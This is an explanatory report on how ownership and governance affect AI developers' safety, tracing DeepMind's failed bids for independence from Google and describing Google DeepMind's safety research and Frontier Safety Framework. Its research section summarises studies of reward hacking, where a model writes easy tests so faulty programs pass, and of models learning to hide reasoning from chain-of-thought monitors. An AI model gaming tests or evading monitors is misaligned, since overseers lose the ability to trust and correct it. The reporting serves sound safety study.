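# Corporate Ownership, Independence and the Safety Record of AI Developers

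## Who owns the leading AI developers, and how ownership could affect safety

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. Meta, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and several Chinese developers also train large models. These developers mostly decide for themselves how to test a model and when to release it. AI safety is the effort to keep such systems from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals people did not intend.

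The developers have very different owners. Google bought DeepMind, and one man controls the company that owns xAI. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. The usual worry about these arrangements is that researchers will find a dangerous flaw that would take months to repair, but somebody above them will want the model released immediately. Ownership partly determines whether the release is delayed. The outcome also depends on who funds the developer, who approves the release, and whether the researchers are good enough to find the flaw.

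### Legal, financial and operational independence

A lab is legally independent when no outside company or person has the shares or votes to appoint its board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. Google DeepMind is not legally independent. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, and Google's chief executive now chooses who runs it.

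Financial independence concerns who pays for a lab's staff and computing power, and how easily the lab could find another funder. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic has contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and that about $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some of the money goes to SpaceX, the owner of Anthropic's competitor xAI, which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for three years to use a data centre, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. A supplier with no votes may still have considerable leverage over a customer that cannot run without its chips, though Zinner notes that the existence of such contracts does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

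Operational independence concerns release authority, the power to approve, delay or stop a model's training or release. At OpenAI, a safety and security committee can halt releases, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. At Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu has overseen Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app since August 2026. He reports directly to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, whose memo appears in Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. This arrangement puts research and product under one person and leaves unclear who below Pichai could refuse a launch without being overruled.

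A lab can have one kind of independence without the others. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth around $135 billion, slightly more than the nonprofit's $130 billion stake, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation*. Yet only the nonprofit appoints the board. Release authority gives a lab little independence if an owner granted it and can withdraw it. The stricter idea of institutional independence therefore means a lab's freedom to make safety decisions that an owner, investor or controlling founder cannot overturn.

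### The legal forms, and who holds what

A subsidiary is a company wholly or mostly owned by another company, its parent. DeepMind became a subsidiary in 2014. A division, such as Microsoft AI, is even more closely tied to its parent because it is not a separate company and has no board of its own.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, its board must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows directors to sacrifice profit for safety but does not oblige them to do so in any particular case.

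A nonprofit, which has no shareholders, controls a profit-making company by appointing its board. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the business behind ChatGPT, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Under stock-exchange rules, a "controlled company" is a listed company in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The exchange exempts it from some ordinary requirements, such as having an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because of its trust's power over the board.

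A strategic investor buys a stake in a company partly because of other business between them. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for the equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026, by Zinner's account.

In December 2026 the ten developers stood as follows. Mistral and DeepSeek have published no prospectus, so their shareholdings are the least certain.

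| Developer | Owner or controlling voter | Main funders | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's own business | Unit of a listed company |
| Meta's AI lab | Meta, where founder Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Meta's own business | Unit of a listed company |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Microsoft's own business | Division of a listed company |
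| xAI | SpaceX, where Elon Musk was to hold 85% of the votes under its May 2026 prospectus | SpaceX's satellite profits and outside investors | Part of a listed Texas company |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and other investors | Unlisted public benefit corporation under a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | A trust that elects four of seven directors; co-founders with 50.1% of the general vote | Public shareholders, Amazon, Google and chip suppliers | Listed public benefit corporation |
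| Mistral | Founders and private investors, no parent company | Private investors, with the chip-equipment maker ASML the largest in its 2025 round | Private French company |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer, his hedge fund; a $12 billion outside round was near in October 2026 | Private Chinese company |
| Qwen team | Alibaba | Alibaba's own business | Team inside a listed company |
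| Z.ai | No parent company | Chinese technology and state-backed investors; public shareholders since January 2026 | Chinese company listed in Hong Kong |

Anthropic's row is open to dispute because the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Five of the ten developers are part of larger companies that also sell other products. The other five have heavily overlapping backers. Google owns one developer outright and 13.4% of Anthropic. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Microsoft runs its own lab and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. This shared ownership complicates comparisons that treat the developers' safety records as independent.

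### What "safety" refers to

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Safety competence is a developer's ability to find, measure and fix dangerous behaviour in its models, as distinct from its stated intentions. Safety performance covers how the models behave in practice, what incidents occur, and what the developer decides when caution is expensive.

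A lab that publishes an excellent method for catching a model that lies to its users is doing alignment work. If its staff can apply the method to their newest model before launch and repair what they find, the lab also has competence. But if management launches the model unrepaired because a rival launched last week, the lab's performance is poor, however good its papers are. A clean record can also mislead, because a developer with weak models and few users might go for years without an incident and not know how to handle one.

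Ownership probably affects performance most directly, because an owner's orders take effect when a model is released. It affects alignment work and competence more slowly, through budgets and hiring.

### How an owner could make a lab safer

A parent company with profits from other businesses can pay for safety work that earns nothing, and can keep paying in a bad year. xAI is an example of this kind of subsidy, though for AI spending in general rather than safety work specifically. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, and profits from its Starlink satellite service subsidise much of the group's AI spending, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. The subsidy is limited, since Starlink's operating profit of $4.42 billion in 2025 was less than a quarter of SpaceX's capital spending, and the group as a whole lost $4.94 billion.

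An independent lab has to keep raising money from investors. Nairametrics reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion amid doubts about the scale of investment in AI. If steady funding mattered a great deal for safety, OpenAI's safety teams and testing budgets would shrink at such times while those at Google and Meta held up.

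A wealthy parent company could also give safety researchers more computing power. To learn how the largest models behave, researchers have to run them, on chips that product teams also want. Meta's capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, according to CNA, and a parent on that scale could easily spare hardware for safety research, though it may not do so. A strong effect would show in the share of a lab's chips that safety teams receive, and in experiments on newer and bigger models than researchers at labs with rented hardware can run.

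Ownership can also affect safety through reputation. A large company that sells advertising or office software worldwide has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does. One would expect its lab to delay embarrassing models, withdraw faulty ones quickly, and care more about failures that make headlines than about dangers outsiders cannot see. The historical evidence for this is mixed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*), so competition can outweigh the fear of embarrassment. A controlling owner can also choose to bear the cost of a damaged reputation. Advertisers left the social network X after Musk bought it, and its advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, according to Semafor.

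Legal exposure works in a similar way. A rich parent company is worth suing, and a listed company must disclose its risks to shareholders. If this made labs safer, they would disclose more and fix known faults sooner after a takeover or stock-market listing. But lawyers may discourage disclosure. Participants at a 2023 workshop on good practice at AI labs named liability as an obstacle, because a risk that a lab has identified and disclosed can become evidence against it in court. Owners can also reduce legal exposure. CNA reported that SpaceX's prospectus contained provisions that force some shareholder disputes into arbitration and restrict where others can bring claims.

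### How an owner could make a lab less safe

The most familiar fear is that owners will rush developers. Schuett and colleagues warned in their ethics-board paper that commercial pressure might lead companies to cut corners on safety. If owners were the source of that pressure, testing periods would shorten before a parent company's product events, and reports on a model's risks would come out after the model. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet's 2026 reorganisation of Google DeepMind followed model delays and several prominent departures. That would fit an owner impatient with delays, but models run late for many reasons besides safety testing, and Pichai wrote in his memo that he and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had long discussed Hassabis's new role.

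Independent labs face this pressure too. Schuett and colleagues used the term "mission drift" for the gradual shift from safety towards profit that may follow new investment, and they expected the same risk from a merger or takeover. They also noted reports that disagreement over OpenAI's commercial strategy led key employees to leave and found Anthropic. OpenAI had no parent company at the time. Blaming an owner for a rushed release therefore requires showing that the lab would have waited longer without that owner.

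An owner may also control what researchers publish, and might hold back a paper that would help a rival or make a product look bad. One sign of this would be fewer papers about flaws in the company's own models while papers about flaws in other companies' models kept appearing. A fall in the total number of papers would be much weaker evidence, because some findings are dangerous to spread. Schuett and colleagues list reviewing risky publications among the ways a company can reduce harm.

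Reassignment of safety staff is harder to see from outside. A parent company can move researchers to product work, or place them under managers responsible for launch dates, without overruling a safety finding. If this happened, long-running safety projects would end soon after reorganisations, and their staff would move to product teams or leave. Departures alone are weak evidence, because rivals recruit constantly. Google lost leading AI staff to Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before its reorganisation, according to ITPro.

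Finally, whoever appoints the leaders can remove them. If owners often used this power to override safety decisions, leaders who refused a launch would lose their jobs within months and their successors would reverse the refusal. But a chief executive who expects dismissal may give way first, so a lack of dismissals does not show that the power has no influence. The same power could protect safety if the holder used it against a reckless leader. NDTV Profit explained that Anthropic's trust can elect and remove a majority of directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, so it holds this power only indirectly. At SpaceX, nobody can in practice remove Musk, because he is chief executive and chairman and holds most of the votes.

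### What experts thought in 2023

Independent boards are the remedy people most often propose for these harms. One place to look for expert support is the best-known survey of the field, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In April and May 2023, 51 of the 92 experts invited responded to 50 statements about what labs that aim to build AGI should do, on a scale from -2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). About half of the respondents came from the labs themselves.

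Respondents agreed with almost all the statements, with a mean score of 1.39. A board risk committee scored 1.4. An internal audit team that is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board scored 1.3, as did outside audits of a lab's governance. Assessing a model's risks before release scored 1.9. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of the statements had raised agreement.

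The survey's 50 statements did not include an independent board, so it does not measure expert support for one. The idea came up only when respondents could add practices of their own. One suggestion was a board of independent directors with technical safety expertise and a mandate to put benefits for society above profit, and another was an independent advisory board on safety and ethics. The survey is also dated. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues could find no public sign that any of the labs had a board risk committee. The Standard reported that by late 2026 Anthropic's board had a two-member committee on safety and risk.

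A committee of this sort needs more than formal status to be effective. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board for three years. According to Schuett and colleagues, the company announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

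## DeepMind's attempts to win independence from Google, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind's founders wanted stronger protection from Google than an advisory committee could give. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started the company in London in 2010 to build AGI. From 2013 to 2021 they negotiated on and off about how much control Google would have over any AGI they built. Google made them several promises, but the founders never obtained a structure that would have stopped Google from overruling them.

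### The terms of the 2014 sale

DeepMind could have stayed independent for a while. The journalist Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the company had plenty of cash before the sale and that Hassabis planned to pay for research by designing games. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. By Hodson's account, Google's money attracted Hassabis, but he was reluctant to give up control. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity, and insisted that it stay in London.

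Google also agreed to set up a board to oversee ethics and safety. In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017), the early DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn said that to the best of his knowledge another bidder had offered better financial terms. He said DeepMind chose Google partly because of the promised board, which he understood would be neutral. Tallinn did not know the details of the negotiations, so his account is second-hand. If he is right, the founders gave up money for this promise and presumably expected Google to keep it.

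The founders also secured a condition against military use of DeepMind's technology. Little, if anything, seems to remain of that condition since Google made a deal in April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use its technology. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal.

The most ambitious term was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hodson first reported. A person familiar with the sale told him that the two companies signed it in the year before the acquisition. The contract gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind might create. Hodson's source believed that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board, which would make it less neutral than Tallinn understood. DeepMind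 refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

Even if the contract was as strong as Hodson's source believed, it covered only AGI. Google could presumably launch any lesser system without the board's consent, including the models DeepMind was likely to build in the following years. Somebody would also have to decide that a system counted as AGI before the board's power took effect, and Google would have had a strong commercial reason to argue that it did not.

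### The ethics board's only meeting

The public learned about the ethics board through a leak, and the companies never named its members. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, a chapter of which appeared in *Colossus* magazine, describes a single oversight meeting. It took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, since Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind.

The attempt failed because the outsiders who cared most about powerful AI had their own plans. Four months after the meeting, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google's lab. A reviewer needs to know a lab's plans to judge them, and neither DeepMind nor Google could safely share such plans with someone backing a competitor. Qualified people without this conflict would have been hard to find in 2015, when few outside the large technology companies took AGI seriously.

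DeepMind's public statements were more hopeful. At a press conference in January 2016, the Guardian asked Hassabis about the board, and he replied that it had convened and was "progressing very well". He added that its main purpose at that stage was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson said that outside experts needed a long time to get up to speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the delay, arguing that a board concerned with long-term dangers should be set up well rather than quickly. That is a reasonable argument for forming a board slowly, but it does not justify a board that has stopped meeting.

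Hodson nevertheless wrote about the Ethics Board in 2019 as though its powers were still in force. His account and Mallaby's are compatible, since a contract can remain valid while nobody uses the committee it created.

### Project Mario

With the ethics board making no progress, the founders tried to change the legal position of the whole lab. Their talks with Google, which Mallaby says were called Project Mario, went on for years, and the two sides considered at least three ways of loosening Google's control.

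One plan would have made DeepMind a semi-independent company within Alphabet, with a board of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. If the board decided by simple majority, Alphabet's directors would have needed the votes of at least two outside members to approve a launch over DeepMind's objections, and DeepMind's directors would have needed at least two to block one. In practice, the outside members would have decided what was released, so the choice of those members would have mattered more than any other term. The SpaceX meeting had already shown how hard it was to find suitable people.

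Google had clear reasons to dislike this plan. Alphabet would have kept paying for DeepMind while holding a third of the votes on what happened to the technology. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* noted in 2021 that Google's executives were also saying repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI. By then Google was counting on AI for its main business, so letting DeepMind govern itself was riskier than giving a speculative side project the same freedom.

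Another idea was to bring in money from outside Alphabet. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was reportedly willing to provide $1 billion. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge, so Hoffman's money would have covered roughly eighteen months of losses at that rate. DeepMind had little income of its own. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services and spent £200 million on staff alone, according to Hodson.

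Outside funding would not by itself have given DeepMind authority over releases. Alphabet would still have appointed the board if Hoffman and others had bought a minority stake. Selling them a majority would have replaced one owner with several, who might have become just as impatient for a return. As the sole shareholder, Alphabet also had to consent to any sale, and it did not need the money. The offer was probably more useful as a bargaining tool, because it made it more believable that the founders would leave and start again.

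The founders' main source of leverage was their ability to leave. Hodson reported that many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have had them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. But leaving would have been expensive. The founders had to stay for several years to collect their full payment from the sale, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the date back by two years. Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100 million. Hodson thought Hassabis was unlikely to leave anyway, because he cared about money mainly as a way to continue his work, which Google was funding.

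The founders also proposed a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, reproduced in part in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Under such a structure, the board would have decided what to release and been bound by a stated purpose, while Google would have provided funding without an owner's right to give orders. Of the three proposals, only this one clearly offered institutional independence, provided that Google did not also choose the board.

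Google replied that such a structure made no sense given how much money it had already put into DeepMind, according to The Verge's summary of the Journal's reporting. This is a serious objection, since few companies would pay for years of losses and then hand over the result. But it also shows how much the timing had hurt the founders. Before the sale, they had cash in the bank and, if Tallinn is right, a better offer from someone else, and Google had not yet spent anything. Every year that Google covered DeepMind's losses strengthened its claim to control the lab.

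Google called off the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A board of this kind cannot protect a lab from its owner, because its members work for the owner, though they may well understand the technology better than outsiders would and can stop a project.

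The account of the talks comes from unnamed people, but DeepMind did not deny it. In a statement to The Verge, DeepMind acknowledged that it had explored different structures within Alphabet and said it was continuing with "operational autonomy". The claim of autonomy may have been accurate, since Hodson had found two years earlier that Google had not interfered much with DeepMind's work.

### The panel that did operate

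DeepMind did let one group of outsiders examine its work. In February 2016 the company created DeepMind Health, a unit under Suleyman that worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients with acute kidney injury. Streams did not use AI at the time, but it used patients' records, and people were nervous about a Google company handling them. DeepMind therefore appointed nine independent reviewers to watch over the unit.

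The reviewers had unusually broad powers, which Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, described in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*. They could look at anything except confidential patient data. They signed no confidentiality agreements and could tell the press or the public whatever they thought appropriate. They had a budget to commission their own investigations, and DeepMind Health had no say over their published annual report. At the time, Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement in comments collected by the Science Media Centre and said that other companies working with sensitive data should copy it.

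The reviewers used these powers to hire a security firm, which examined everything from Streams' code to the physical protection of the data centre, and to publish the firm's report in full, including the handful of minor faults it found. When Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow something similar, it said there was no need because it already knew its software was secure.

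The panel faced a harder case at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust that had begun working with DeepMind in 2015. The trust had transferred the records of 1.6 million patients, according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law by providing patients' details to test the app. The ruling was against the trust and not DeepMind, which had acted as a data processor, handling the records on the trust's behalf while the trust remained responsible for them.

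The panel had commissioned its own legal opinion, which also found that DeepMind had been a processor and had not broken the law. DeepMind paid for the opinion, but Huppert thought that it did not know whom the panel had hired until afterwards, and he wrote that the panel would have published the conclusions whatever they were. A later audit by the law firm Linklaters found the hospital's use of Streams lawful but recommended improvements. DeepMind nevertheless admitted, in a statement quoted by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data and had given too little attention to patients and the public.

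The Royal Free case is good evidence that the panel was independent enough to publish an embarrassing finding, but little evidence that such a panel can prevent harm. The work with the hospital had started before the panel existed, and the regulator, which had legal powers, made the ruling. The reviewers had no authority over the release of Streams. They could criticise a decision in public, and DeepMind could then change it or accept the criticism and carry on.

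DeepMind often made changes in response to criticism. After the panel complained in 2017 that DeepMind Health had done too little to involve the public, the unit set up a patient advisory group, and the reviewers wrote a year later that no other area of its work had changed as much. The unit also published its new hospital contracts and dealt with the security faults. Outside scrutiny seems to have made it better at its job, although most of the evidence comes from the reviewers themselves.

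One reviewer, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he feared the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. They said that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, a board member from outside management, and that Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Huppert replied that the freedom to speak openly made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected.

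Both men were partly right. The reviewers could speak freely, while non-executive directors usually have to keep a company's secrets. But the reviewers had no vote, whereas directors can vote on a company's decisions and help to dismiss its chief executive. Under rules the panel agreed to in 2018, DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final decision on new reviewers, and reviewers would give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

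In its June 2018 report, the panel asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet instructed it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change if the current managers left. The panel advised the unit to find ways to make both its separation from Alphabet and its public promises last. Dominic King, replying for DeepMind in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that the panel's challenges made the unit better.

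In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health into its new health division. The partner hospitals received three days' notice, according to documents that Hodson cited. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind maintained that the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent and that the data would not be available for other Google products. The promise about data may therefore have been kept, but the panel that was supposed to check it no longer existed. The research side of the unit returned to DeepMind, the applied side went to Google, and Huppert wrote that neither used an equivalent panel afterwards.

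Huppert called the experiment a mixed bag and identified a weakness in the panel's design. The reviewers could inspect almost everything inside DeepMind, but because they had signed no confidentiality agreements, DeepMind could not tell them about Alphabet's affairs, including any plans Alphabet might have for the unit.

### Influence from inside the company

Hassabis later came to believe that influence inside a company does more for safety than formal structures do. His experience partly supports this view. The ethics board achieved nothing visible, years of talks about legal forms ended with Google's refusal, and a reorganisation ended the health panel. Meanwhile, DeepMind became one of the strongest AI labs in the world.

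Money is a large part of the argument. Mallaby's biography credits the sale with giving DeepMind a parent company rich enough to fund it, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lacked, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). DeepMind's loss rose from £282 million in 2017 to £477 million in 2019, and Google kept paying. By contrast, Hodson reported that Google put its internet provider, Google Fiber, on hold once it became clear that a return would take decades. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise that money from investors and replace the computing power that Google supplied. It might have ended up with excellent safety rules but models too weak for those rules to matter.

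Working inside the company also has advantages. An executive hears about a launch while colleagues are still debating it, and can object before the company announces a date. The health panel's experience supports Hassabis on this point, since its reviewers could not be told about discussions at Alphabet that a senior manager might have joined. An insider can also trade favours. DeepMind's scientific successes brought Google good publicity when critics were accusing it of invading privacy and spreading fake news, and Hodson described this publicity as one source of Hassabis's power over Google.

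The failure of DeepMind's formal structures is poor evidence against formal structures in general. The reviewers served a unit that DeepMind's owner could abolish, and the plans discussed in Project Mario never took effect. A contract backed the Ethics Board, but it covered only a technology that did not yet exist. DeepMind never had a board that held binding power over its releases and that Google could not remove, so nobody knows how one would have performed.

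Influence has a mixed record too. Hassabis had about as much as the head of a subsidiary could hope for, with loyal staff, a run of famous results and a sympathetic superior in Larry Page, the Google co-founder who was then chief executive of Alphabet. He still could not persuade Google to grant the independence he had sought for years. Page stepped down in December 2019, Sundar Pichai replaced him, and the talks ended sixteen months later. Page's departure may not have caused this, since Google's growing reliance on AI would explain it equally well, but it shows how quickly an insider can lose an ally.

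Outsiders also have no good way to check whether influence is working. If Hassabis tried to talk his colleagues out of a dangerous launch, the public would probably never hear of it, whether he succeeded or failed. The health panel's reports, by contrast, are still publicly available.

The strongest objection is that influence lasts only as long as the person's position. The health reviewers had seen this danger when they asked what a new chief executive could undo. It became a practical question for the whole lab in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. He also became Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), so he may keep a good deal of informal power. But several engineers told Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) that they feared the barrier between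 DeepMind and Google was breaking down without him. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) quoted an engineer as saying that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California. The spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its research autonomy under its new head, Kavukcuoglu, although Pichai can change that arrangement at any time.

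## Google DeepMind's safety record inside Google since 2023

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in April 2023, two years after ending talks about DeepMind's independence. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) presented the merger as a way to make faster progress and to build more capable systems safely. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models. By August 2026, the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). A mistake in testing a Gemini model could therefore reach far more people than a mistake in Streams could.

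Several groups work on the safety of Google DeepMind's models. Alignment researchers develop methods for understanding and controlling the models. A responsibility team of about 90 people tests them for dangerous abilities and studies how chatbots affect their users. The internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the lab's research and projects. Its chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

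### Alignment research

In August 2024 Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at the lab, wrote that its AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. They did not give a headcount, so outsiders cannot compare the team's size with that of teams at other labs, or tell whether it grew faster than DeepMind as a whole.

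The team's fullest plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues published in April 2025. They thought it plausible that somebody would build AGI by 2030. They concentrated on misuse, where a person uses a model to do damage, and misalignment, where the model knowingly causes harm that its developers did not want.

They proposed countering misuse by identifying a model's dangerous abilities early, then limiting who can use them and watching for abuse. They also wanted strong protection for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards.

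Shah and colleagues' plan for misalignment starts with training. People have to judge a model's answers to train it, which becomes difficult as the answers get more complicated. Shah and colleagues proposed that AI systems help with the checking. For example, two copies of a model could argue about whether an answer is correct while a person judges the debate. In case this training fails, other systems would monitor what the model does, and the developer would restrict what the model can access.

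Most of this is a research agenda rather than current practice at DeepMind, though the team's experiments have made progress on parts of it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in a task or its grading. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that faulty programs passed them. The researchers then rewarded the tests only for how good they looked to an overseer, whether or not the program later passed, which removed the incentive to make them easy. However, a model trained this way may fail to learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer does not recognise it as good.

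Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have a second model read it for signs of bad intent. This method fails if the first model can hide what it is doing. Another experiment, reported in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025), found that hiding was difficult when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning. Models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

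In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe is a small program that uses little compute to check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The researchers found that existing kinds of probe missed misuse when the input was very long, and they designed new ones that handled long inputs better. Google then used probes of this sort in the public version of Gemini.

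The research on probes is a good example of what a lab inside a large company can do. The researchers had access to the internal workings of a commercial model, which outside academics rarely get, and the company soon used their results in a product. A lab does not need a parent company for this, however, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can also study their own employers' models.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

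A safety framework is a published policy that lists dangerous capabilities and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to its own list of versions. The April 2026 version, 3.1, was still the latest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

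Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two types of threshold. A "critical capability level" is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if Google took no precautions. A "tracked capability level", new in version 3.1, is a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Risk | Type of threshold | What a model at this level can do | Recommended security level |
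|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Critical | Help the same people enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattack | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
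| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ |
| Loss of human control | Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out serious loss of control | None specified |
| Faster AI research | Critical | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past | 3 |
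| Automated AI research | Critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

The security levels describe how well Google should protect a model's weights from theft or tampering. They follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. Google added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with precautions against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups.

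Google tests a new frontier model against these thresholds before releasing it outside the company. It also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level as an early warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how near it is to the critical level and draw up a plan. If the model reaches the critical level, they have to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after what the document calls "the appropriate governance function" has accepted that argument.

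Google's rules for using a model internally depend on the type of risk. If a model reaches a threshold for loss of control or AI research, Google requires a review before high-risk internal use as well as before release, because the model could do damage without leaving the company. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires a review only before external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop employees from misusing the models.

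Google can also consider its competitors when it judges a risk. If another company has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little danger. It may also accept security below the recommended level if that matches what other developers do. This is reasonable up to a point, because withholding a model achieves little when anybody can use a similar one. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for all.

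The threshold for loss of control may be the hardest to apply. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, called its definition notably vague and pointed out that Google had not explained which tests would decide whether a model had reached it. DeepMind does have suitable tests. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) described five of a model's ability to get around oversight and eleven of its ability to understand its own situation. None of the models tested at the time showed a worrying level of either ability.

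### The commitment to pause

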